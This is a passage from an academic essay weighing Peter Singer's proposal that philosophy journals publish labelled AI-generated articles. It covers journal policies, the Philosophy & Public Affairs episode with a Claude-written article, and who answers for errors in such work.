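The loss of thinking matters to Singer's own argument, because he says that journals exist to advance both knowledge and understanding. People can know something on somebody else's word. A student who reads in a reliable textbook that a theorem is true knows that it is. To understand the theorem, she must also grasp why it is true, and be able to explain it, apply it to a new case or say what would change if one of its assumptions were dropped. Philosophers disagree about how to define understanding, and some consider it a kind of knowledge, but the difference in this example is clear. That difference is particularly important in philosophy, where a conclusion such as "punishment is unjust" is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it.

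A field could therefore accumulate more true claims while fewer people understood them. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described talking to someone at OpenAI who estimated that he had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but he thought only about ten of the papers were worth reading. Easwaran had also heard, but was not sure, that AI systems are worse than people at producing ideas that mathematicians can reuse. If so, they might use up open conjectures without contributing many reusable ideas.

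Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, predicts that AI systems will drive a significant portion of philosophical research, and welcomes this. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog raised a corresponding worry about science, that AI could excel at generating results while scientists become less able to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. Another reader asked why further AI tools could not take over interpreting and applying the results. Leaving that to AI might be enough for a new drug, since patients can benefit without knowing how it works, but not for ethics, if part of the point is that people should see for themselves why an action is wrong.

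This is not yet a reason against publishing an AI-generated article. Nobody else can study the article or gain understanding from it while it stays in a contributor's files. Braham expected mathematicians to engage immediately with an ugly but correct AI proof and try to make it more readable. Philosophers could do the same with an obscure but promising argument.

Readers can study only so much, however. Suppose that the philosophers in a small field can together read 300 new articles a year carefully enough to understand them. If journals add 300 AI-generated articles to the 300 they publish by people, the philosophers will still understand only 300. They gain if the AI-generated articles they choose are more illuminating than the ones they no longer read, but they lose if they also stop writing, because authors usually understand their own articles better than anyone else does.

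The greater danger to understanding is thus that people will stop writing, which they could do whatever journals decide. A commenter quoted by Leiter Reports (2026) suggested that understanding something through one's own work, alone or with others, may have intrinsic value for philosophers that outweighs any gain in efficiency. That is a good reason for philosophers to keep doing the work, but it is a reason for a journal to refuse AI-generated articles only if accepting them would lead many philosophers to stop. Nobody in these exchanges offers evidence of how large that effect would be. A journal that published two such articles a year would presumably have little influence on anyone's habits, but if every leading journal accepted them without limit, philosophers could face considerable pressure to use AI to keep up.

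People might also lose something when an AI system makes a discovery first, even if they later understand it perfectly. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, recalls growing up with the idea that making a discovery is one way for a person's life to go well. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the view that a machine cannot really discover anything, which would leave the honour to the first person who understands its output. They argue that a discoverer does not need special cognitive capacities such as awareness of its own thinking or understanding that extends beyond any one domain. If they are right, an AI system can make a discovery that a person might otherwise have made.

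Rejecting the article would not undo its result. The editors could leave the discovery for someone else to make only by keeping the result secret, which would deprive everyone who might have used it in the meantime. Lederman's ranking of values gives little support to such a policy. In the version of his essay in Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas publication, he calls work that meets other people's needs clearly good in itself, "unlike discovery".

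### The charge of human pride

Singer suspects that resistance to his view is also an emotional response. At the end of the essay, as Your Democracy reprinted it, he traces this resistance to the same pride that once kept people believing that the universe revolves around the Earth and made them unwilling to accept that humans descended from other animals. This resembles what philosophers call a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it.

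Suppose a father believes that his daughter is the best violinist in her school. If he would believe this however she played, his confidence is no evidence of how well she plays. She may still be the best, and treating the origin of his belief as proof that it is false would be the genetic fallacy. A successful debunking argument shows that people's conviction doesn't support a belief, but it doesn't weaken independent evidence, such as the verdict of a judge who has heard all the pupils play.

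To debunk the resistance to AI-generated articles in this way, Singer would need to show that pride causes it and that the critics have no good independent reasons. He offers no evidence about the cause. In Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI*, ChatGPT made a similar diagnosis of an earlier dispute over an AI research tool. It attributed much of the reaction to anxieties about academic identity and the meaning of intellectual life, but this was a conjecture about the commenters' motives based on what they wrote. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument in Daily Nous wondered whether critics feared losing their special status. Another commenter, ERW, replied that he could simply read their criticisms, such as that AI is unreliable and encourages bad intellectual habits.

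Pride may well lie behind some claims that humans think better than machines, especially when people make them without examples. But it explains other parts of the critics' case poorly. Schwitzgebel's third premise depends on the unflattering facts that people read their own drafts carelessly and don't know why they choose their words. Boudry enjoys good AI-generated poems, which ought to hurt human pride at least as much as good AI-generated opinion articles do.

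The comparison with astronomy and biology is also imperfect. Copernicus and Darwin made factual claims, which scientists came to accept because of the evidence, even if pride motivated some of the opposition. A critic of Singer can accept all the facts about what LLMs can do and still think that journals should not publish their articles, because the dispute is partly about what journals are for. Supporters have motives too, including enthusiasm for new technology and the wish to publish more with less work, but these don't show that Singer is wrong.

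Singer does not use the charge of pride as a premise, and in the sentence before it he invites good reasons against his view. Schwitzgebel and Boudry had published their reasons a few months earlier, and Singer could answer them without judging either man's pride.

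## What other journals have tried

*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, has come closest to doing what Singer proposes. In the summer of 2026 it knowingly published an article mostly written by Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic. Before the end of August it had decided to ban AI-authored content. One of its editors defended the ban by citing a purpose of journals that Singer's argument leaves out.

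### An article mostly by Claude

The article's only named author is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on Daily Nous, Goldstein compares his role to that of a supervisor who intervenes heavily in a paper written with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest of the work.

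Goldstein may be responsible for much of whatever is good in the article. The case shows that an established journal will publish a text written mostly by an LLM when a professional philosopher directs the work. Singer's argument also covers articles generated from a one-line request, which would be a harder test. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), describes the article as entirely Claude's work, but Goldstein's account doesn't support this.

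Goldstein mentions Claude's part in the acknowledgements, which the journal prints at the end of an article, and Svensson adds that Goldstein included a report on how he had worked with Claude. Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, the editor in chief, explained that the journal could not name Claude as a co-author because its publisher, Wiley, does not allow it. Someone who looked only at the first page would have assumed that Goldstein wrote the text. Singer wants the contributor's role to appear alongside the article, where readers would be less likely to miss it.

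Brennan accepted that journals might need to require more prominent disclosure when an author uses AI on this scale. Linacre reports that Brennan hoped to raise such questions by publishing the article, and expected the arguments in the comments to inform the journal's eventual policy. An editor who wants a debate has a reason to publish an article apart from its quality, so publication is weaker evidence that the article met the journal's usual standard. The case is therefore less useful as a test of Singer's third premise, that an AI-generated article could satisfy the best reviewers.

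Goldstein's own reason is closer to Singer's. He wants to discover "new, important truths", and thinks that philosophers who use AI well will discover more of them. His post, which also gave colleagues eight tips for using AI, had attracted more than 340 comments by late September. Svensson found the commenters either furious or delighted. Many complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsily written. She replied that philosophy had this problem long before AI. If the complaint is fair, the article has a flaw that Singer lists among his reasons for rejection.

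### The reversal

Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University, an associate editor of the journal, announced the ban on X on 24 August, eleven days after Goldstein's post. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes him as saying that journals have at least two functions, to spread new knowledge and to identify and credential talented researchers. He added that scholars have many other ways to share knowledge but few to credential talent. By talent he roughly means an ability that people exercise on their own or with other researchers, which seems to leave out what a person can do only with an LLM.

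Lazar can accept everything Singer says about the value of a good AI-generated article. He gives a reason for journals to put credentialing researchers ahead of spreading knowledge. If other institutions can spread knowledge but only journals can credential researchers, journals should protect their credentialing role. This would defeat Singer's argument if other ways of sharing knowledge were good enough and openly publishing AI-generated articles made journals worse at identifying talent.

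The first condition is doubtful. Anyone can post a paper online, so its being there is no evidence that it is worth reading. A commenter on Daily Nous argued that if AI systems begin to produce important results in philosophy, the discipline should publicise them through its journals, since that is mainly how it publicises worthwhile work. Selection also becomes more valuable as more text is produced, and Schuklenk says that submissions to journals are increasing exponentially because of AI drafting. Repositories and blogs can take over distribution from journals more easily than selection, which matters because Singer's first premise is about publishing the best work.

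Whether AI-generated articles would harm the value of publications as credentials depends largely on whether they are labelled. Suppose a journal publishes 25 articles a year and five carry a notice that an LLM wrote them. A hiring committee can disregard those five, and the other 20 are as good a sign of talent as before. If the five replace human work, five people lose a publication, but if the journal publishes them in addition to 25 human-written articles, nobody does. Unlabelled AI-generated articles do more damage because a committee can't tell which ones to disregard. A ban keeps those out only if editors can recognise them, and it also prevents people from submitting AI-generated articles honestly.

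However, a label printed beside an article does not appear on a CV. On a CV, Goldstein's article looks like any other publication in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and a committee with 200 applications to read may never open it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who writes the blog digressionsimpressions, would welcome a system that separated prestige from the circulation of knowledge. He points out that scholars once showed their worth in other ways, such as calligraphy or speaking a dead language fluently. But he doubts that teaching and mentoring could generate the same prestige, because prestige depends on scarcity and fine distinctions of skill. His doubt gives Lazar some support, at least until universities find another way to choose between candidates.

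Lazar's argument is therefore strong for a journal whose name can help someone get a job, but weaker for the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, where authors who use a pseudonym gain no credential unless they later claim the work. Since Singer limits his proposal to publications like his own, Lazar could be right about *Philosophy & Public Affairs* without refuting Singer.

### More than true claims

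Goldstein's talk of discovering truths drew a different objection, about what philosophy is for. Lazar touched on it in October, when he launched an annual conference and volume called *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes him as saying that the series treats philosophical progress as more than "the accumulation of true claims". Lazar thinks meeting in person matters especially now that an AI system can produce a superficially plausible paper at the first attempt. Singer could agree with most of this, since he counts understanding as well as knowledge among the aims of journals.

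In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Daniel Kaufman (2026) ridicules the idea that philosophers are accumulating important truths. He observes that they have disagreed about free will and the basis of morality for millennia, and that theories return after their opponents have supposedly refuted them. He thinks philosophy resembles literature in that it expresses a particular person's history, outlook and voice. On this view, the source of a philosopher's ideas is crucial, and an AI-generated article would be defective as philosophy even if every inference in it were valid.

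One commenter replied that the lack of agreement is a selection effect, because questions such as whether matter is made of atoms moved from philosophy into the sciences as people made progress on them. Another, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate results about arguments even when they can't agree on which theory is true. They know, for instance, which objections a theory of mind has to answer and which versions of it fail. He expected AI to become very good at this work, because much of it consists of trying many combinations of claims and objections.

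Kaufman's account fits an essay on grief or beauty better than an article showing that two popular principles of justice conflict. A reader can check the conflict and learn from it even if the article has no personal voice. Journals publish many articles that add a distinction, an objection or a counterexample to an existing debate, and Kaufman gives little reason to refuse an AI-generated article that does this well.

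### Was the experiment worth it?

Linacre thinks *Philosophy & Public Affairs* was right to publish Goldstein's article even though it then changed course. He argues that editors do well to question and test a ban on AI in writing articles before they adopt it, even if the ban may seem obvious. He thinks the volume of responses justified the decision, and that the episode helped the journal define what it wants from an article.

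This is a good defence of publishing one such article, but it does not support publishing them regularly. The journal also did not wait to see how the article would fare. Eleven days after Goldstein's post, philosophers had had little time to reply to the article or use its argument in their own work, so the editors learned much more about how strongly their colleagues felt about its origin than about whether it advanced knowledge.

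Svensson's simpler argument in its favour is that readers know Claude wrote Goldstein's article, which is more than they know about much of the text people now produce. Max Noichl's estimate of AI use in philosophy journals, presented on Daily Nous, suggests that other authors have used AI with much less publicity, though the estimate varies with the detector and its settings.

Other journals had already published AI-generated text on purpose. A cultural science journal opened a special issue with an openly peer-reviewed editorial by a human and an AI agent, according to *Meta-Editorial* (2025). *Human-Machine Communication* published David Gunkel's paper "Prompted by me. Generated by ChatGPT". One academic responded with *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel “Co-Authored” with ChatGPT*, which urges other academics to refuse as well and objects that Gunkel, in his note on his process,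 gives up responsibility for the text. If many readers took this attitude, a journal could publish a good AI-generated article without advancing anyone's understanding.

### What other policies permit

Most journals' policies concern how a human author may use AI, so the editors have to decide what still counts as assistance. The *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* has a strict policy. Its *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that they have not used generative AI for the content, style or citations, and allows the editors to publicly retract an article if they find that its author broke this condition. This excludes even an article in which ChatGPT only improved the style of a paragraph. The *Science* journals, by contrast, dropped their own ban and decided to accept AI-written text and figures if authors acknowledge and explain them, according to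 Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023).

*Ethics* announced a policy in December 2025 that falls between these two. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reproduces the rules. The journal will not consider a submission that an AI system authored or co-authored, because AI cannot take responsibility for its claims and sources. But authors may include AI-generated text if they disclose which tools they used and how. Presenting an LLM's sentences or its list of objections as one's own counts as plagiarism. Authors may also have to trace an objection suggested by ChatGPT to the person who first made it, since the LLM's training data may have included that person's work.

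Douglas Portmore, the editor in chief, explained in the comments that the rules are mainly about taking credit. He didn't think an author who has ChatGPT rework an awkward sentence without mentioning it is claiming somebody else's work. But when Kenny Easwaran asked about diagrams whose code Claude had written, Portmore replied that he would be expected to disclose this under the policy.

The editors of *Ethics* also disagree with Singer about what follows from honest disclosure. They value human creativity and, other things being equal, may consider content less publishable if it did not originate with the author, even when nobody is misled. A sufficiently good contribution from an AI system could presumably outweigh this. Goldstein supplied the thesis of his article and disclosed his use of Claude, but the editors could reasonably regard a system that wrote most of the text as a co-author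 and refuse to consider the submission.

A policy like this gives authors a reason not to disclose their use of AI, as the philosopher Nicolas Delon noted in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026). He worried that disclosure would make editors and reviewers think less of a paper. Singer's proposal would reduce this incentive, because editors could not reject a paper merely for its declared origin. Some of the incentive would remain if reviewers saw the declaration and judged the arguments more harshly because of it.

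The Open Library of Humanities, which publishes humanities journals, pays more attention to how much of the work the AI system did. Its *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) allows authors to use AI to correct grammar, tighten phrasing or translate an article, but not to generate their main argument wholesale or write the majority of the text. The philosopher whose first language is Portuguese may therefore write a complete article in Portuguese and have an LLM translate it. If the LLM instead turns her rough notes into an English article, she probably breaks the rule, even though the argument is hers in both cases and the two English texts might be much alike.

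Goldstein's article would probably break this policy too. This is not certain, because the policy lists majority-AI text as a way of passing off an AI system's work as one's own, and Goldstein did not hide Claude's role. Each journal's editors decide whether a declared use is acceptable.

Authors must declare substantial uses of AI to the editors, and the publisher's model statement includes the prompts. The publisher's journals don't have to print the declaration. Minor uses need no formal declaration, partly because a public declaration could disadvantage people who rely on AI tools for accessibility, such as disabled authors who dictate their work. Singer's public labels would raise the same problem if they covered such uses, so he would need to say how much AI involvement a contributor has to reveal.

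*AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (Everett, 2026) describes how editors shaped the publisher's AI policy. The first draft required authors to declare any use of an AI tool. One respondent objected that this would soon be like asking people to report every Google search, and the publisher limited the requirement to substantial uses. Another suggested that authors simply declare that they had not used generative AI. A third, whose view was closer to Singer's, suggested that journals make authors document every non-trivial use and stop restricting AI to particular tasks. The publisher adopted some of this but kept its limit on AI-written text.

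Only nine of the publisher's 34 journals responded to the first draft and six to the second. Everett takes the drop as a good sign that the revision had dealt with most concerns, though some editors may have lost interest. With so few replies, the consultation is more useful for its arguments than as evidence of what humanities editors want. Some editors elsewhere do require authors to report all their AI use. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, ask contributors to the *American Journal of Political Science* to disclose any AI tool they used in the research or the manuscript and to describe the tasks it performed.

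| Venue | AI-written text | Disclosure | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | Allowed in part; no submissions authored or co-authored by AI | Tools and how the author used them | The human authors |
| Open Library of Humanities | Editing and translation allowed; not the majority of the text | Substantial uses, to the editors | The human author alone |
| Hidalgo, in *Why I Made a Journal for AI-Generated Papers* | Welcome | The journal's name reveals the origin | Not specified in his essay |

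### A separate journal

César Hidalgo, known for his research on networks in economic development, created the Journal for AI-Generated Papers, listed in the last row. Hidalgo argues that scholars already use AI widely without disclosing it, mixing its output with their own. He objects to passing off AI-generated work as human work, or the reverse, but not to using AI in itself. He expects AI-generated papers to be common in 20 years and wanted to explore early what a dedicated venue for them might look like.

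Papers in Hidalgo's journal advance through stages by collecting endorsements, and too many failed attempts can lead to a ban. Hidalgo wrote the original rules, but members now vote every month on the next month's rules. They can change, for example, how many endorsements a paper needs or who may give them. This lets the journal test rules much faster than an established one could. It also gives power over the standard to people who submit papers and may want an easier route to publication.

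A separate journal for AI-generated papers avoids several of the difficulties that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* ran into. Nobody will mistake a paper there, even one listed on a CV, for evidence that its contributor can write philosophy unaided, because the journal's name shows how the paper was produced. Readers who dislike AI-generated work can avoid it, and reviewers know what they are agreeing to read. Human authors don't have to compete with LLMs for the same editors' attention.

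But it does little to bring the best work to a field's readers. A philosopher who works on punishment follows the journals that publish on punishment, and is unlikely to search a collection of papers grouped together because an LLM wrote them. She might never see an AI-generated paper that raises a serious objection to her theory. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) proposes a separate venue within philosophy, which would at least bring together papers that philosophers might want to read. But philosophers would still have to look in two places, and decide whether endorsement in the new venue meant as much as acceptance in an existing journal.

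A dedicated journal may also have trouble attracting good papers. As long as better-known journals forbid AI-generated articles but can't reliably identify them, a contributor with an excellent one may be tempted to submit it to one of those journals without declaring the use of AI. The dedicated journal would then receive more of the weaker papers, and readers would have less reason to look at it. An established journal could avoid some of this by publishing AI-generated articles in a separate section, after the usual review. The articles would reach the journal's regular readers, and contributors could list the section on their CVs. Lazar might still object that the section took up reviewers' time without helping to identify any talented researchers.

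*Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation will hold a conference at New York University in April 2027, in the hope of coordinating the field's response. The editors in chief of *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and *Mind* are among those who have agreed to attend. Easwaran doubted that so large and diverse a field could or should agree on one response, and preferred that smaller communities try different ones without undercutting each other too much. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* could then keep its ban to protect credentials while a journal like Singer's accepted labelled AI-generated articles. Singer's journal would probably receive many of the submissions that the others refused.

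## Authorship, responsibility and declared roles

A journal that accepted labelled AI-generated articles would have to decide whose name to print with them and who would answer for their mistakes. Publishing organisations have written many rules about AI and authorship since ChatGPT appeared, but most of these settle whether a journal may name an AI system as an author. Singer asks instead whether a journal may publish AI-written text. A journal can answer the two questions differently. It could publish an LLM's article with no named author, only a note saying who submitted it. In theory, it could also list an LLM as the third author of a paper written entirely by people, because the LLM had found the central counterexample.

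### What the rules cover

In the essay that Your Democracy reprinted, Singer acknowledges that the organisations and publishers who set standards for journals consider it settled that "AI cannot be a co-author". He cites 2026 guidance from CASRAI, an organisation that works on standards for research information. This rule covers only who is named as an author, so an editor could comply with it and still publish an article that an LLM had written.

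COPE (2023) likewise states that "AI tools cannot be listed as an author of a paper". An AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work, and because it is not a legal entity, it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. COPE allows authors to use AI tools in writing, but they must disclose which tool they used and how, and they are fully responsible for the manuscript, including the parts the tool produced.

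The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has more detailed rules, which are influential well beyond medicine. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

1. She contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. She drafted the text or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
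3. She approved the final version.
4. She agrees to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation.

ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The section on AI that ICMJE (2026) added to its recommendations in January does not forbid AI-written text either. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* requires authors to disclose and check such text, and warns that hiding it may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

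Both bodies' rules assume a human author who used an AI tool. If an LLM wrote an article and a person only submitted it, COPE's rule that authors are fully responsible would apply to nobody. These rules don't prohibit an editor from publishing such an article, but they include no guidance on who should be responsible for it.

Some rules do restrict the text itself. The medical journal *JAMA* no longer wants AI to generate opinion pieces, letters or online comments, according to RheumNow (2026). In *AI and authorship*, Branas and Levine (2026) argue that in science, humans should still come up with the original research question and make the final judgement of the evidence, and that it is not enough for a person to approve a largely machine-directed process at the end. Their lists allow AI for "hypothesis generation" but not for "idea generation", which suggests how hard it is to draw such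 a line.

Brian Earp, who edits the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, wrote in a comment on Daily Nous that its sister journal, *JME Practical Bioethics*, was preparing a special issue on doing ethics with AI. He wants contributors to debate when, if ever, an ethics or philosophy journal should publish work that AI has substantially generated.

### Why an author must be answerable

COPE and ICMJE say very briefly why an AI system cannot be an author. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend the claim at length. They write about AI systems that can plan and carry out research, as well as write it up, with little supervision. Their argument is roughly this:

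1. If a paper turns out to be flawed or fraudulent, someone must bear moral responsibility for it, so an author has to be capable of bearing it.
2. Only a moral agent, who can act on moral choices, is capable of this.
3. Current AI systems are not moral agents.

Therefore, current AI systems cannot be authors.

To explain moral agency, Resnik and colleagues describe a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but can't yet make decisions based on moral principles. We might instead blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise. Resnik and colleagues think a moral choice requires an understanding of one's duty and an inner motivation to fulfill it. They see too little evidence that AI systems have what such a choice requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness or the capacity for guilt. They admit that their view is controversial and that future systems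 might qualify as moral agents.

An editor could reach the same conclusion without a theory of consciousness. An LLM has no career to lose, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time somebody complains. It can answer questions about an article, sometimes very well, but a journal has no obvious way to penalize it for a careless mistake.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI systems can't answer for papers but points out that many human authors can't either. A statistician on a large medical study may barely understand the hypothesis, and sometimes nobody on the team understands every part of the paper. Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a criterion, in which case AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly and stop recognising many people as authors. Or they could ask each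 author to answer only for their own contribution. An LLM would not qualify under either of the last two options, so by Levy's reasoning AI systems can be authors only if journals drop accountability altogether.

His examples are also less typical of philosophy. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, cite a count in which 17 per cent of papers published in major philosophy journals in 2021 had more than one author. The sole author of a philosophy article can normally answer for all of it, so an editor who expects this is making a modest demand.

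The accountability argument is therefore a good reason not to list LLMs as authors, but a much weaker reason to reject their texts, because a person can answer for a text without having written it. Schuklenk thinks journals require a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Anyone who has checked and approved an AI-drafted manuscript could vouch for it in this way. Schuklenk notes that Drummond Rennie of *JAMA* and his colleagues argued for guarantors long before LLMs existed.

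*Beyond AI disclosure* (Tursunbayeva, 2026) calls for a named person who can "reconstruct and defend each claim" in a published work. If journals adopted this standard, the guarantor of an AI-generated philosophy article would usually have to be a philosopher, because defending the claims would mean defending the argument. Someone with no training in philosophy could confirm that forty cited articles exist, but couldn't say whether a new objection defeats the thesis.

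Resnik and colleagues set out three duties for scientists who use AI systems in research. They should oversee the system carefully, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They should prominently disclose the system's name, its version and what it did. After publication, they should answer questions, correct errors and face allegations of misconduct if the system invented a citation or copied text.

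Singer proposes only a duty to disclose, and he does not ask contributors to name the system. He could add the other two duties without weakening his argument, since none of his premises depends on letting people submit articles they have not read. A philosopher would have less to do to meet these duties than a laboratory scientist, who has to supervise experiments as well as read the result.

### The four roles

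Singer would ask contributors to state their role in creating the article, and suggests four:

- An *author*, which he does not define further.
- A *co-author*, with other people or with AI.
- A *prompter*, who gave an AI system a specific prompt that led it to generate the article.
- A *corresponding agent*, who only submitted the article and dealt with the editors about any revisions.

The journal would print the declared role and the detector's estimate beside an accepted article. A reader might see "prompter; 97 per cent AI-generated" but would not learn whether the prompt was one line or ten pages, or whether anyone had checked the references.

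Someone who called herself a co-author with AI would imply that the AI was also an author, which would seem to conflict with COPE and ICMJE guidance. Singer could reply that the label describes her work and that the journal need not list the LLM as an author. Listing it would also be difficult under the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*' own ethics statement, which requires all authors to consent to the final version. Resnik and colleagues argue that only a moral agent can validly consent to publication.

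The roles also overlap. Hurshman and colleagues imagine a Professor Smith, who gives a junior researcher called Charlie a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the argument and the references before adding her name. By ICMJE's criteria she is an author, though she wrote none of the text. They also imagine a Professor Jones, who does the same with an LLM instead of Charlie, and conclude that if Smith is an author, so is Jones. Simon Goldstein similarly compared his role in his work with Claude to that of a doctoral supervisor.

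Jones could honestly call herself an author under the ICMJE's criteria. She could also choose "co-author with AI", because an LLM wrote the text, or "prompter", because her instructions led to it. If she chose "author", the journal would print that word beside an estimate close to 100 per cent, and many readers would suspect her of lying. Singer needs either more precise definitions or a short free-text statement of what the contributor did.

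More precise definitions would be hard to write. In *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation*, editors agreed that people must remain accountable but struggled to say where assistance becomes delegation. One asked, "How much drafting assistance is too much?" *Credit Where Credit Is Due* classifies the AI system's contribution instead of the person's, on a scale from tool and assistant to collaborator and autonomous discoverer. This would at least distinguish Jones's LLM from a spelling checker, but an editor would still have to decide whether a system was an assistant or a collaborator.

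### One article, four contributors

Suppose the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* publishes an article arguing that governments may pay people to donate a kidney. One sentence cites a 2015 paper in which a philosopher called Okafor claims that poor people are incapable of consenting to such a sale. Okafor never wrote the paper; an LLM invented the reference. She finds the claim insulting and writes to the journal to ask who is responsible. In each version of the case below, the text is the same but the contributor, Elena, has done different work.

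In the first case, Elena is an author in the ordinary sense. She devised the argument and wrote the sentences, but she asked an LLM for opposing views and copied one without looking it up. COPE's rule directly covers this case and makes her responsible for the mistake, just as she would be if a research assistant had supplied the reference.

If Elena had a human co-author, Tomas, who surveyed the literature while she developed the argument, he could explain how the reference got in. Under ICMJE's criteria, Elena would still share the duty to have the problem investigated and resolved. If journals instead asked authors to answer only for their own contributions, Tomas alone would bear the blame. But if an LLM had written the survey, that rule would leave nobody to answer Okafor, so Elena has to answer for the whole article. She therefore has more responsibility when she works with an LLM than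 with Tomas, although the label "co-author" might suggest that she has less.

Singer's label "prompter" fits Elena whether she wrote three pages setting out the thesis, the main objections and her replies, or typed "write an article defending payment for kidneys" and submitted the result unread. Either way, she can truthfully tell Okafor that she never claimed to have checked the references. Resnik and colleagues would still hold her responsible, and they argue that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. Under US research regulations, recklessness can be enough for a finding of misconduct. But those rules concern scientific research, and a philosopher who declared herself a prompter might never have agreed to anything similar, so the journal would have to make checking a condition of submission.

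Finally, Elena may be only a corresponding agent. An AI system, given a general instruction to look for neglected arguments in ethics, chose the topic and wrote the article, and she emailed it to the journal. When the reviewers asked for changes, she passed their comments to the system and returned the new version. She can also forward Okafor's complaint to the system and may receive a gracious apology, but it will not come from someone who made the mistake and is sorry for it. Under Schuklenk's proposal, Elena would answer for the article as guarantor because she submitted it. Singer does not say that she would, so by default Okafor's complaint falls to the editors who published the article.

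If an agent helps revise the article, reviewers may also be unable to rely on the author to resist bad advice. Suppose a reviewer says that the thesis is too strong and that the article should defend payment for kidneys only in rich countries. A human author has to decide whether she still believes the original thesis, but a corresponding agent may have no view about paying for kidneys and every reason to accept whatever change gets the article published.

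Editors can prevent some false citations without knowing who is responsible. The Prindle Institute (2026) quotes an editorial in which Schuklenk says his publisher's automated reference check would have eliminated, before peer review, a manuscript that another bioethics journal had let through. The Journal of Controversial Ideas also aims to detect citation manipulation at screening or during review, using AI tools where appropriate. A reference check would catch Okafor's non-existent paper. It would be less likely to catch the misrepresentation of a real paper, which is more common in philosophy and can only be detected by someone who reads the source.

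### The journal's own authorship rule

Singer's journal requires authors to make a substantive contribution "in the form of ideas, analysis, data collection or writing". Elena meets this requirement as an author or co-author. As a prompter, she meets it if she supplied the thesis and the replies, but hardly if she only typed a single line. As a corresponding agent, she contributed nothing on the list. The statement puts lesser contributions in the acknowledgements, so if hers fell short, Elena would be acknowledged in an article with no author.

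Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem. They think the solution is to involve people more from the start. If it is too late for that, someone might still audit the analysis or propose another interpretation of the data. Elena could similarly reconstruct the kidney argument, check the sources and reply to an objection that the LLM missed. This would probably improve the article and give Okafor somebody to write to. But requiring such contributions would also tempt people to add a token paragraph to qualify as authors, and it would exclude a case Singer wants to include, an excellent article with no human contribution to its content.

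If Singer wants to keep the corresponding agent, the journal could amend its statement to let articles appear without an author. The journal's authors own their articles, which it publishes under a Creative Commons licence, so an article without an author may have no owner to grant the licence. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, argues that copyright law treats authorship as a status that carries responsibility, and that some AI-generated outputs leave an "authorship gap". The journal could still publish an article that has no owner, but the editors couldn't simply use their standard terms. Scholars citing the article would have a smaller problem, since ICMJE tells authors not to cite an AI system as an author.

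### When the contributor is pseudonymous

The journal's critics worried about responsibility well before anyone proposed publishing AI-generated articles in it. In 2018, after Singer and his colleagues announced the journal, the philosophers Dang and Habgood-Coote wrote an article in *The Conversation* criticising its use of pseudonyms. They argued that named authorship lets researchers claim credit and helps readers decide how seriously to take a paper, but that its most important function is to make people responsible for what they publish. Their example was the 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. They argued that nobody could have held Andrew Wakefield to account for this fraudulent work if his name had not been on it. They feared that pseudonymous authors would claim their papers if they were well received and disown them if not.

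Two of the editors replied to this kind of objection in Times Higher Education when the first issue came out. Jeff McMahan said people who demand accountability really mean authors should expose themselves to online vitriol. Francesca Minerva asked how an author can be accountable if that "means wanting them to get fired". She added that requiring real names makes it easier to cancel people.

This is a good reply to critics who would punish an author for an unpopular conclusion. It does not deal with careless or dishonest work, for which even a defender of academic freedom may want to hold someone responsible. An academic who writes an offensive but careful article about kidneys should keep her job. If she made up Okafor's paper, Okafor and the readers are owed a correction, and the editors may reasonably refuse to consider her next submission.

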